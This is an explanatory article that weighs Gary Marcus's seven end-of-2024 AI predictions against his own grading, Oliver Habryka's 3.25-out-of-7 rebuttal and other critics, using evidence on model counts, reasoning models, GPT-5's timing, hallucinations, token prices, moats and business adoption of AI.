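# Gary Marcus's 2024 AI predictions, his grading of them, and Oliver Habryka's rebuttal

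## What Marcus predicted in March 2024 and how it was graded

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought. In the interview *Not on the Best Path*, Hoffmann introduced him as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. On 10 March 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions on X about where AI would stand at the end of that year. He later judged all seven essentially right.

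Two other writers disagreed in mid-2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of AI, gave the list 3.25 points out of 7. Zvi Mowshowitz mostly sided with Habryka and called the list about half right in *AI #123*, an early July issue of his weekly AI newsletter. All three graded the same seven lines, so much of the gap between Marcus's 7 and Habryka's 3.25 comes from how they read and scored them.

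### AI in March 2024

The predictions were about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for almost a year no other company had a model that was clearly as good.

That had changed only weeks before Marcus posted. On 8 March, the programmer Simon Willison listed four models released in the previous four weeks that scored near or above GPT-4 on standard tests: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. He wrote in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison 2024) that not all of them clearly beat GPT-4, but each was a contender, and a month earlier there had been none. Many people also expected OpenAI to release a much stronger successor, GPT-5, soon.

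### The seven predictions

The post began "Prediction: By end of 2024 we will see", which gave every item the same deadline, a little under ten months away. Marcus (2025), in *China just redefined the global AI race*, an essay in *Fortune*, reproduced the whole post. These are the seven items in his wording, each with a short explanation:

1. "7-10 GPT-4 level models". A GPT-4-level model is one about as capable as the GPT-4 of March 2023. Marcus did not say how to measure this.
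2. "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The words in brackets allow for GPT-5 to appear, so long as it disappoints.
3. "Price wars". AI companies would undercut one another.
4. "Very little moat for anyone". A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business.
5. "No robust solution to hallucinations". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.
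6. "Modest lasting corporate adoption". "Lasting" could describe the adoption, or it could limit the claim to whatever adoption lasts.
7. "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways". Marcus did not say whether this included companies that sell chips to AI developers.

Habryka and Mowshowitz both reproduced the list without its opening line. That line matters somewhat because "we will see" leaves unclear whether a model counts if a company announces it before the deadline but releases it afterwards. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), in December 2024 and released it after the deadline.

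Marcus also set out the same ideas at greater length, and more cautiously, in essays on Substack. In *Happy 1st Birthday, GPT-4*, written within days of the post, he suggested that AI "might be" reaching a plateau and that companies seemed "tentatively" to be converging on GPT-4's level. He expected price wars, saw no huge moat for OpenAI and called profitability an open question. He also acknowledged a lot of progress in putting GPT-4-class models into practice, but described most of that work as preliminary. People graded the post on X, which has none of these qualifications.

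The list contains nothing about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Marcus's prediction that agents would be unreliable comes from his later list for 2025.

### Marcus's own grading

At the turn of 2024 to 2025, Marcus reviewed his record in *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI* before making new forecasts. He called the March list perhaps his core set of predictions and judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". He attached one "possible asterisk", for o3, because OpenAI had announced the model but had not released it or opened it to broad scrutiny.

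His reasons take up one paragraph, and in several places they do not quite match the original wording. He wrote that there were now "many" GPT-4-level models but did not mention the predicted range of seven to ten. He judged corporate adoption against what most people had expected, whereas the post had simply predicted that it would be modest. On profits, he excluded hardware companies such as Nvidia and noted that most of the companies involved had so far lost money. That fits "modest profits" reasonably well, but it is hard to reconcile with seven to ten companies splitting those profits.

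Marcus did admit mistakes in the same post, though none of them concerned the seven:

- He had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big funding round, and it then raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion.
- He had overstated the case that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. He gave himself partial credit for this one.
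- Events had not confirmed his 2023 suggestion that OpenAI might come to be seen as the WeWork of AI, after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed. He thought OpenAI was still far from safe.
- AI-generated misinformation had spread as he had warned, but with less effect than he had feared.

Marcus returned to the list within weeks, in *Fortune* on 27 January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released cheap models that came close to the best American ones, and Marcus argued that essentially all the trends he had foreseen had accelerated. He added that there was still no GPT-5.

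### Habryka's inversion test

In mid-2025, Habryka opened his LessWrong critique by explaining that Marcus had asked him for it and claimed to have got "7/7 correct". Habryka added that he did not really know why he had agreed. That score does not appear in Marcus's review at the turn of the year. It is firmer than his earlier verdict, "pretty much right on the money", and, as Habryka quoted it, has no asterisk for o3.

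Vague predictions are easy to defend afterwards because almost any outcome can be made to fit them. To address this, Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and judged which of the two looked more correct given what had happened. He then turned that judgment into a score from 0 to 1, with intermediate values for mixed cases.

For the prediction of price wars, he wrote an opposite prediction that AI companies would not have to cut their prices often to stay competitive. He saw a good deal of aggressive price competition, though less than he had expected, and decided that Marcus's version was closer to what happened. He gave Marcus the point, although he thought the prediction was too loosely stated to judge properly. He did not write an opposite for the prediction about hallucinations because he thought Marcus was plainly correct.

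The table gives his scores, with Mowshowitz's verdicts beside them.

| Prediction | Habryka's verdict | Habryka's score | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | False as stated, but pointing at something real | 0.35 | Clearly false |
| No massive advance | False | 0 | Depends on the wording |
| Price wars | True enough | 1 | Clearly true |
| Very little moat | Ambiguous, leaning towards true | 0.8 | Depends on the wording |
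| No robust solution to hallucinations | Unambiguously true | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Extremely false | 0 | Clearly false |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | False, with a little credit | 0.1 | Depends on the wording |
| **Total** | | **3.25** | **About half right** |

Habryka wrote out only three of these numbers: 0.35, 0.8 and 0.1. They add up to 1.25. Adding 1 for each of the two predictions he called true gives the 3.25 he announced, so the two he called false counted as 0.

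He thought a reader could quibble over one or two points, and that a total of 4 out of 7, or maybe even 5, "wouldn't be completely crazy", although 5 would be seriously stretching things. In the discussion that followed, he also accepted 0.2 as a reasonable score for "no massive advance", which would make the total 3.45.

### How others judged the list, and Marcus's reply

Mowshowitz judged the predictions without giving points. He found two clearly false, those on the number of models and corporate adoption. On the number of models, he held that a result above or below a forecaster's range counts as a miss. He found the predictions of price wars and hallucinations clearly true, but remarked that they were not the boldest. Whether the other three were true depended on exactly how one defined their terms, and he thought many of the questions should resolve to "well, kind of".

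lhl, who posts about AI on the social network Nostr, also graded the first four predictions. lhl thinks poorly of Marcus's recent commentary but found that he had done fairly well on some of the predictions. lhl counted the prediction about the number of models as right and "no massive advance" as wrong, and gave half a point each for price wars and moats, for a total of 2 out of 4. Habryka's scores for the same four add up to almost the same total, 2.15, but the two graders agreed on only one of the predictions.

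Marcus rejected Habryka's critique in a reply on LessWrong. He called it "incredibly uncharitable", biased and "redolent of motivated reasoning", and argued that anyone could nitpick almost any set of predictions in the same way. He objected most strongly to getting no credit for the absence of GPT-5. He wrote that he would gladly respond in more detail to a serious and balanced investigation of his predictions over time, starting with an article he published in 1998. Another commenter in the thread sided with him on almost all of the seven predictions.

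The charge is only partly fair. Habryka gave Marcus the benefit of the doubt on price wars and moats, and awarded him more than a third of a point for a range he thought Marcus had missed. Marcus has a better complaint about profits. Habryka counted Nvidia's earnings against him, but a prediction about profits "split 7-10 ways" reads more naturally as one about the companies that make the models. A third commenter suggested that neither man was arguing in bad faith. Marcus and Habryka talk to people with very different expectations of AI, so they could disagree about how bold a forecast was.

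### Why no score can be exact

Part of the difficulty is the inversion test. It works well when the inverted statement is the logical opposite of the prediction, so exactly one of them is true. Habryka's inversion for the number of models meets this condition, because any number outside the predicted range of seven to ten makes the inversion true.

Several of his other inversions leave outcomes that fit neither the inversion nor the original prediction. For example, he wrote that adoption would be either very close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. Adoption that was quick without breaking records would fit neither that statement nor the ordinary meaning of "modest". The grader then has to decide which of two false statements is less wrong, and the answer depends on how extreme he chose to make the inversion.

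Such a gap can help the forecaster as well as hurt him. The plain denial of "very little moat for anyone" is that at least one company has a substantial moat. Habryka's inversion was a much stronger claim, that a leading company would have a position robust enough to extract large amounts of money without worrying much about competition. Few companies in any industry would meet that description, so Marcus's prediction looks better compared with Habryka's inversion than with the plain denial.

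Inverting a prediction can also settle in advance what it meant. Habryka's opposite of "no massive advance" was that there had been a massive advance in frontier AI in 2024. This left out GPT-5, which Marcus regarded as his explicit yardstick, so GPT-5's absence could no longer count in his favour.

Marcus's list was also hard to grade because it had no resolution criteria, meaning rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction is true or false. For example, the count of GPT-4-level models depended on the measure used. Habryka counted mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and found more than 20. Willison, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, used a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots and found 70 models from 18 organisations above the original GPT-4. A commenter on LessWrong showed that Marcus could have avoided some of the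 argument over GPT-5 by predicting that during 2024 no company would release a system as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3, with the gain coming from larger-scale training on text.

Marcus gave no probabilities either, so nobody can compute a standard accuracy score for his predictions. A common one, the Brier score, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 95% to a prediction that failed scores about 0.90 on it, and one who gave 60% scores 0.36. Readers can't tell from the post whether Marcus was nearly certain about hallucinations and much less sure about GPT-5, or equally sure of both. Habryka's total gives all seven predictions equal weight, so a safe forecast counts as much as a bold one.

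Marcus has made other forecasts on more precise terms. Around the same turn of the year, he agreed a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI could do a set of named tasks by the end of 2027. They published the terms in advance and clarified the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. Brundage pledged to donate $20,000 to a charity chosen by the winner. Marcus also sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence, though these labels are too coarse to put into a Brier score.

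## The predictions about technology: the number of models, no massive advance, hallucinations

### "7-10 GPT-4 level models"

Habryka based his verdict on this prediction mainly on a list from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Epoch AI searched for every publicly known model trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The first was GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By mid-2025 the list included 33 models. Epoch AI thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out.

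Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch had to estimate it. For some models it used the size of the model and its training data, or the hardware and the training time. For others it used test scores. It fitted a curve for each test that linked compute to score in models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched the other model's score. Epoch checked this method by leaving out each known model in turn and estimating its compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch put Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by this method, so its true figure could easily be on either side of the line.

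Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the line, yet lhl counted it as GPT-4 class. By December 2024, Willison was running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which he considered GPT-4 class, on a 2023 laptop. The line is also rather low, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4 itself took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice as much. Habryka accepted that compute is not ideal but thought it better than most other simple measures.

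He named 20 models from 2024. Four of them do not belong in the count:

- Inflection-2 came out in November 2023.
- Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025.
- OpenAI did not release o3 until 2025.
- o1-mini did come out in 2024, but Epoch considers it too small to have reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra is a borderline case. Google announced it in December 2023 but opened it to the public in February 2024, so it stays in the count. That leaves 16 models from the same 11 developers as Habryka's 20: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.

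| What one counts | Number | Within 7–10? |
|---|---|---|
| Models Habryka named | 20 | No |
| Those released in 2024 and above 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 | No |
| Developers of those 16 | 11 | No, by one |
| Models released in 2024 with at least GPT-4's own compute | 9 | Yes |
| Developers of those 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Organisations above GPT-4 on Willison's leaderboard | 18 | No |

The nine models in the fourth row include o1. Epoch has no figure for o1, but OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. This count suits Marcus best, but it's hard to defend. It leaves out Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Willison had already listed as rivals to GPT-4 in March 2024. It also leaves out GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo because they date from 2023. Marcus predicted what "we will see" by the end of 2024, which could well include older models, and adding those two makes 11.

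Counting developers is a more reasonable way to read the prediction in Marcus's favor. He wrote "models", but he used the same range for the companies that would share the profits, so he may have had one leading model per company in mind. lhl's verdict makes sense only if developers are counted, because the list behind it has 13 models from nine developers, or ten developers with OpenAI.

In his reply to Habryka, Marcus conceded that 7–10 was an underestimate. He still asked for credit, because he remembered only about two such models at the time and people being surprised when he said they would become widespread. Willison's list from two days before the post makes the forecast look less daring. With GPT-4 and the four contenders, there were arguably five models already, so Marcus needed only two more in almost ten months to reach seven.

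A LessWrong commenter recalled that people in Habryka's circle commonly expected dozens of GPT-4-level models by mid-2023, based on how many chips Nvidia planned to make. Another forecaster predicted in January 2024 that someone would release an open GPT-4-level model that year, and judged in *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* that Llama 3.1 probably qualified.

The same commenter pointed out that Marcus would have been right had he written "7+". Mowshowitz was equally strict about ranges. An upper limit makes a forecast more informative, and a forecaster who would have earned extra credit for hitting a narrow range should lose some for missing it. Marcus correctly predicted that GPT-4-level models would become common but underestimated how many there would be, so Habryka's 0.35 seems fair.

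### "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)"

This prediction's main claim is that there would be no massive advance, and it includes a parenthesis about GPT-5. Another system could make a massive advance even if GPT-5 did not appear, and Habryka thinks this happened in 2024.

He had OpenAI's reasoning models in mind. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Users do not see o1's full chain of reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini the same day it introduced o1, and the full o1 in December.

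The table compares some of the year's new models with GPT-4-class models on the same tests.

| Test | GPT-4-class model | New model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics for top US school students) | GPT-4o: 12% | o1: 74% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPT-4: 32.5% | o1-mini: 67.2% |
| NYT Connections (word puzzles) | GPT-4o: 26.5 | o1-preview: 87.1 |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | GPT-4o: about 5% | o3: 87.5% |
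| Aider (editing code) | GPT-4: 66.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 84.2% |

The AIME figures come from OpenAI and are for one attempt per problem. When o1 made 64 attempts and OpenAI took the most common answer, the score rose to 83%. lhl collected the LiveCodeBench and Aider results, and a LessWrong commenter ran the word puzzles. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reported that o1 did better than 89% of human competitors in programming contests from the website Codeforces, although OpenAI allowed it ten submissions per problem. It also reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

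OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. According to Willison, its ARC-AGI result probably cost more than $1 million in computing, so nobody could have used the model that way in ordinary work. He still considered the model a next step towards solving harder problems.

#### Habryka's case

Habryka called reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the 2017 design on which LLMs are based, mainly because they changed how AI improves with scale. Developers had mostly improved models by using more compute in training. With o1, they could also let a model use more compute on each answer. He did not think it mattered that o3 was unreleased, because he took the prediction to be about technology, not products.

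DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google quickly copied the idea, and all had reasoning models available before the end of the year. A year later, Willison (2025) described reasoning as a signature feature of models from nearly every major AI lab.

Models also advanced in other ways. GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) when it launched, and by late 2024 Gemini could take in up to two million, enough for several books. Models that handle images, sound and video also became common. Willison thought people who complained of slowing progress often missed this. The Aider result in the table did not depend on reasoning either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18 points above the original GPT-4, a larger gain than GPT-4's roughly 8 points over GPT-3.5.

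One weakness in Habryka's argument is his assumption that OpenAI had finished training o3 by the end of 2024. Another commenter replied that the o3 OpenAI announced in December was reportedly a different model from the one it released in 2025, so the released model is poor evidence of what existed before the deadline. This weakens his case only slightly, since o1 was on sale in December and its results were already far above GPT-4o's.

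#### Marcus's case

Marcus replied that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick and that it had not arrived. He said that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that his prediction had been risky.

Marcus's review of 2024 helps to explain why o1 did not impress him as much. In it, he defined a "GPT-5 level" model as one that the community would judge a huge leap "across the board". He expected models like o1 to do well where developers could generate good training data artificially, and to be only incrementally better than GPT-4 elsewhere. That distinction is reasonable, and o1 gained most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. But he published this definition more than nine months after the prediction. In the original post, he wrote "massive advance" and did not require that it cover everything.

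Some commenters shared his doubts. One argued that a better base model improves everything people build on it, but that reasoning models do not. Another thought reasoning models might still prove marginal if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the underlying model already has. This second commenter still judged the year's total progress, from GPT-4 Turbo to o1 and o3, comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and would have given the prediction a score between 0 and 0.2.

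A third commenter leaned towards Habryka because otherwise the result would depend on branding. If OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, a correct prediction would have become false even though nothing else had changed. But he wouldn't have objected to half credit, since one of the prediction's two parts came true.

As worded, the prediction deserves about half credit at most. The words in brackets illustrate the main claim, which was false. But Marcus did write "no GPT-5", and there was no GPT-5, so a score of 0 is too low.

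#### How bold was it to predict no GPT-5?

Forecasts from prediction markets at the time partly support Marcus's account. In these markets, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price gives a rough probability. The figures below come from several markets with slightly different rules.

| Date | Forecast for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 62% for a release before 2025 |
| January 2024 | 76% for a release before 2025 |
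| May 2024 | Median release date of December 2024 |
| September 2024 | 23% for a release before 2025 |
| Late November 2024 | 7% for a release before 2025 |

Commenters on LessWrong reported the first three. The September figure is from Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* and the November figure is from another Manifold market.

Marcus posted in March, between the markets' 76% in January and their roughly even odds in May. The press also expected GPT-5. That month, The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* relayed a report from two anonymous sources that OpenAI planned a summer release. Habryka had doubted that anyone in late 2023 expected GPT-5 within a few months, and the markets support him. But most forecasters did expect a release during 2024, and Marcus was right to predict otherwise.

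He was less alone than "practically everybody" suggests, since a market at 76% still implied about a one-in-four chance that GPT-5 would not be released. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also lowering expectations, saying in an interview that month that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first" (Fortune, 2025). The gap between the previous releases also suggested a later date. Almost 34 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a GPT-5 by the end of 2024 would have followed GPT-4 by less than 22.

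Marcus also protected himself with the words "or disappointing GPT-5". If *p* is the chance that GPT-5 appears in time and *d* is the chance that it then disappoints, his parenthesis comes true with probability

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *d*.

If *p* is 0.76, as in the January market, and *d* is one third, the full parenthesis had a 0.24 + 0.25, or about 49%, chance of being right. Predicting "no GPT-5" alone had a 24% chance. The value of *d* is only a guess, but the calculation shows how much the extra words helped.

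People who ran markets on GPT-5 had to decide in advance whether a model with another name would count. Polymarket's rules, which Struct reproduces, would have accepted one if people recognised it as a successor to GPT-4 in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3, but they excluded anything labelled GPT-4.5.

#### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

According to Fortune, several reports in late 2024 described OpenAI's next big model as behind schedule and over budget. In February 2025 the company released GPT-4.5, which was its largest model yet but not a reasoning model. Epoch roughly estimates that it took three times as much compute to train as GPT-4. Commenters on LessWrong put the figure at about ten times and agreed that OpenAI seemed to find the result somewhat disappointing. One was sure that OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5. Another disagreed, because each earlier full step in the numbering had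 meant about 100 times more compute, so "4.5" was a natural name for a model with ten times more. Either way, Marcus had good grounds for saying that larger training runs alone were bringing smaller gains than many people had hoped.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date a Metaculus forecasting question from H559 (2023) resolved. This was almost 29 months after GPT-4 and seven months after Marcus's deadline. Many users were disappointed. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier models on most tests, but it improved only modestly on o3, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers after complaints about its removal. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

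This does not change the score for 2024, but it bears on the argument about reasoning models. GPT-5 combined a fast model with a reasoning model and chose between them according to the question, so much of its strength on hard problems came from the method OpenAI had introduced with o1. Marcus had declined to count that method as an advance, but GPT-5, the standard he chose in March 2024, relied on it.

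### "No robust solution to hallucinations"

Marcus, Habryka and Mowshowitz all judged this prediction correct, and the evidence from 2024 supports them. In October, OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one correct answer each. GPT-4o got about 38% right and about 61% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. o1-preview got about 43% right and 48% wrong. OpenAI had picked questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so the error rates in everyday use were much lower. But models still gave false answers when they could have said they did not know.

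Ordinary products had the same problem. In the last days of the year, Google Search described *Encanto 2*, a film that does not exist. Willison traced the description to a fan-fiction site. Google had presented the fan fiction as fact, which misleads a person searching about as much as if the system had made the story up.

The word "robust" made the prediction easier to satisfy, because models could make far fewer false statements without having a robust solution to hallucinations. Marcus had made much the same forecast in December 2022, when he predicted that GPT-4 would often hallucinate. In mid-2025 he reused nearly all of that text for *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, with the model number changed.

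A few prominent people did expect hallucinations to go away. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, predicted in 2023 that developers would largely eliminate them by 2025. Marcus deserves some credit for being more accurate than forecasts like that one, but few people who followed the field closely would have bet on a robust solution within ten months.

The Brier score shows how little a forecaster gains from a safe prediction. Suppose most people had given this prediction a 90% chance and Marcus 99%. They would score 0.01 and he would score 0.0001, so he would beat them by about 0.01. Now suppose he had given "no GPT-5 in 2024" a 70% chance when the market gave it 24%. He would score 0.09 against the market's 0.58, an advantage of 0.49, or about 50 times as much. Only the market's 24% is a real figure. Habryka's scale, by contrast, gave Marcus a full point for hallucinations and nothing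 for GPT-5, where he had disagreed with most forecasters and been right.

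## The predictions about business: prices, moats, adoption, profits

The other four predictions are about the AI business, and Marcus has since linked three of them. Ma (2026) quotes him arguing that the race to build data centres has removed any technical moats, and that this has led to price wars, high running costs and low or even negative margins. If Marcus is right, a grader who accepts the predictions about moats and prices should expect the one about profits to hold too. Habryka gave moats 0.8, prices 1 and profits 0.1. He scored profits so low in large part because he counted Nvidia.

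### "Price wars"

Developers charge by the token, with one price for text a model reads and a higher one for text it writes. lhl combined the two into a blended price, assuming three tokens read for every token written. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, so its blended price was (3 × 30 + 60) / 4, or $37.50. At the end of 2024, GPT-4o's blended price was $4.40.

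That comparison exaggerates the fall in prices during 2024 because it starts in March 2023, before OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4 Turbo that November. The table compares prices within 2024, using the same blend.

| Developer | Early 2024 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo: $15.00 | GPT-4o: $4.40 | −71% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: $12.00 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: $6.00 | −50% |
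| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: $5.25 (May) | Gemini 1.5 Pro: $2.20 | −58% |

In each case, customers paid half as much or less for a model that was at least as good. But the most expensive models did not get cheaper. Claude 3 Opus cost $30 and o1-preview $26.25, so the best available model cost nearly as much as GPT-4 had in 2023. Habryka also noticed this and said that a company at the frontier can charge a huge premium.

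lhl gave Marcus half a point because prices had come down in regular steps, without the frenzy of a true price war. Part of the fall also came from cheaper ways of running models, which would have lowered costs even without fierce competition. But lhl did find cut-throat price wars, with companies selling at a loss, in China and among companies that host open models (models anyone can download). DeepSeek V2.5 cost about 18 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B cost 20 to 27 cents. Marcus did not limit his prediction to the best American models, so Habryka's full point is defensible.

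A LessWrong commenter thought the prediction was false because ChatGPT cost $20 a month in 2023 and still did in mid-2025. Another replied that subscribers got "wildly different things" for their money at those two times, and that inflation alone had lowered the real price by roughly 10%. By December 2024, the $20 plan included some use of o1 as well as GPT-4o. Companies can compete by offering more for the same price, so the unchanged price doesn't show that competition was weak. It isn't much evidence of a price war either, and OpenAI added a $200-a-month plan in December 2024.

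Price competition continued after the deadline. In an essay written after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Marcus described a "massive price war". Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, written after August 2026, reported new price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for more than 50,000 businesses, found that the effective price of a million tokens had fallen 41% since March.

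### "Very little moat for anyone"

Marcus based this prediction on how similar the models were. A comment under his review of 2024 gives a definition that suits his argument: a company has a technical moat if it can build something that nobody else will be able to build for two or three years.

OpenAI had no such moat in 2024. Its biggest lead that year was in reasoning models, and three competitors had their own within a little over three months of o1-preview. o1 counts against Marcus's prediction of no massive advance, but how quickly others copied it supports his prediction about moats.

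Habryka instead looked at the leading companies, which had not changed over the years and had each so far defended themselves against competitors. He would not expect this if moats were really weak, but he still leaned slightly towards Marcus.

The group was less stable than Habryka suggested. Marcus noted that larger companies had effectively acquired at least three AI developers, with relatively little profit for their investors. Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of one of them, Inflection, less than two weeks after Willison had listed Inflection's model as a rival to GPT-4. xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, also entered the field.

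But even if Habryka were entirely right about the companies, Marcus could be right about the models. Similar models show that the leaders cannot keep their technology from one another, even if the group of leaders is stable because outsiders find it hard to catch up. Both are consistent with lhl's explanation that money, distribution, good execution and "gobs" of computing power protect the leaders. Those things keep most start-ups out, but they do little to protect OpenAI from Google, which has them too. Marcus wrote "for anyone", which suggests that he meant individual companies, so Habryka's evidence is only a partial objection.

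A moat should also keep customers from going to a competitor, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business customers in 2026. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 30.6% in the first months of the year, while OpenAI's share fell from 36.8% to 35.2%. By August, Anthropic was ahead, with 43.8% against 39.8%.

Few of these businesses had replaced one supplier with the other. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that both companies lost about 4% of their business customers a month, which would be unlikely if OpenAI's customers were leaving for Anthropic in large numbers. By Ramp's count, 50.4% of businesses paid for AI in March, but the shares paying OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 65.8%. At least 15.4% of businesses, or half of Anthropic's customers, must have paid both. OpenAI kept its customers but could not stop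 a competitor from selling to them, which fits Marcus's prediction well. That competitor was another established leader, as Habryka would have expected.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, rejects the related idea that AI would become a commodity, with similar models and prices falling towards zero. He points out that Ramp customers' average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025. That shows strong demand, but demand can grow quickly even when no company has a moat. Habryka's 0.8 seems about right.

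### "Modest lasting corporate adoption"

Habryka took this to mean that adoption would be modest and would last. He accepted that Marcus might instead have meant that only a modest amount of adoption would last, however much AI was adopted by companies at first. Figures for 2024 can show whether adoption was modest, but measuring how much of it lasted requires figures from later years.

#### How much adoption was there in 2024?

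The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until late 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of businesses using AI at 3.7% in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, so it must have been about 5.7% (3.9 / 0.68) in September 2024.

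Surveys of workers give much higher figures. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) describes a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming of more than 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2024, 28% of workers used generative AI on the job, as CFO Dive reported, and 24% used it at least once a week.

Payments are a third measure, one that doesn't rely on survey answers. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) used the bank's records to count small firms that paid for AI services. This count misses the use of free tools and AI built into other software.

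| Measure (US) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September) | 5.7% (September) | 9.6% (September) |
| Workers using generative AI at work | – | 31% (November) | 41% (November) |
| Small firms paying for generative AI | 3.8% | 6.3% | 12.0% |

The Census figure is so much lower than the figure for workers partly because it counts every firm equally, and Allen notes that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. When Dinlersoz and colleagues weighted firms by their number of workers, the share for February 2024 was nearly 9% instead of 5.4%.

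The question was also too narrow. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that in Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any business purpose as use it for production. Marketing and sales are the most common uses. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about "any business function", and its figure rose from about 10% to 17%. The 2024 figure would have been about 10% if the broader question had raised it in the same proportion, and nearly 30% if the European ratio had applied.

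#### Was that modest?

All these measures grew quickly. The Census figure rose by about 55% in the year to September 2024, although most of the increase came before Marcus posted his prediction. The share of small firms paying for generative AI rose by two thirds between 2023 and 2024. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) compared many surveys. It found that firm adoption ranged from 5% to about 40%, but every survey repeated over time showed rapid growth.

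Habryka judged adoption by its speed, and he had no doubt that it was among the fastest of any technology in US history. JPMorganChase's findings give his view some support. It took more than six years for 10% of the small firms that started in 2019 to pay for AI, and 15 months for 10% of those that started in 2024. JPMorganChase calls this unprecedented compared with electricity, personal computers and the internet.

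But a technology can spread at record speed and still not be widely used after a year or two. Many people would call 6% adoption, or even 20%, modest however fast it was growing, and Habryka's inversion did not allow for such a middling result. The comparison with older technologies also favours AI, because firms had to buy expensive equipment to use computers, whereas those that first paid for AI in 2024 typically started at about $20 a month.

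Mowshowitz also called the prediction false, comparing AI adoption with that of almost every other technological advance in modern history. Marcus had measured adoption against people's expectations for 2024, which were very high.

#### Trials and adoption

Marcus replied to Habryka that many corporations had tried AI, but "proofs of concept are not adoption". He said many articles and surveys described companies that had tried it without getting the returns they expected. One critic answered that the prediction was about adoption, and that a company can adopt AI and still get disappointing returns.

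Marcus's distinction is fair, and it exposes a weakness in Habryka's evidence. Habryka wrote that every corporation in the world was trying to adopt AI and that even very slow-moving industries were rushing to do so, but both statements describe attempts rather than lasting adoption. A commenter suggested a better test, using the example of a company that tries out robots in one warehouse. Adoption is lasting if the company extends the robots to most of that warehouse, then starts on a second and announces plans for many more, but not if it is still working on a small trial at the end of the year.

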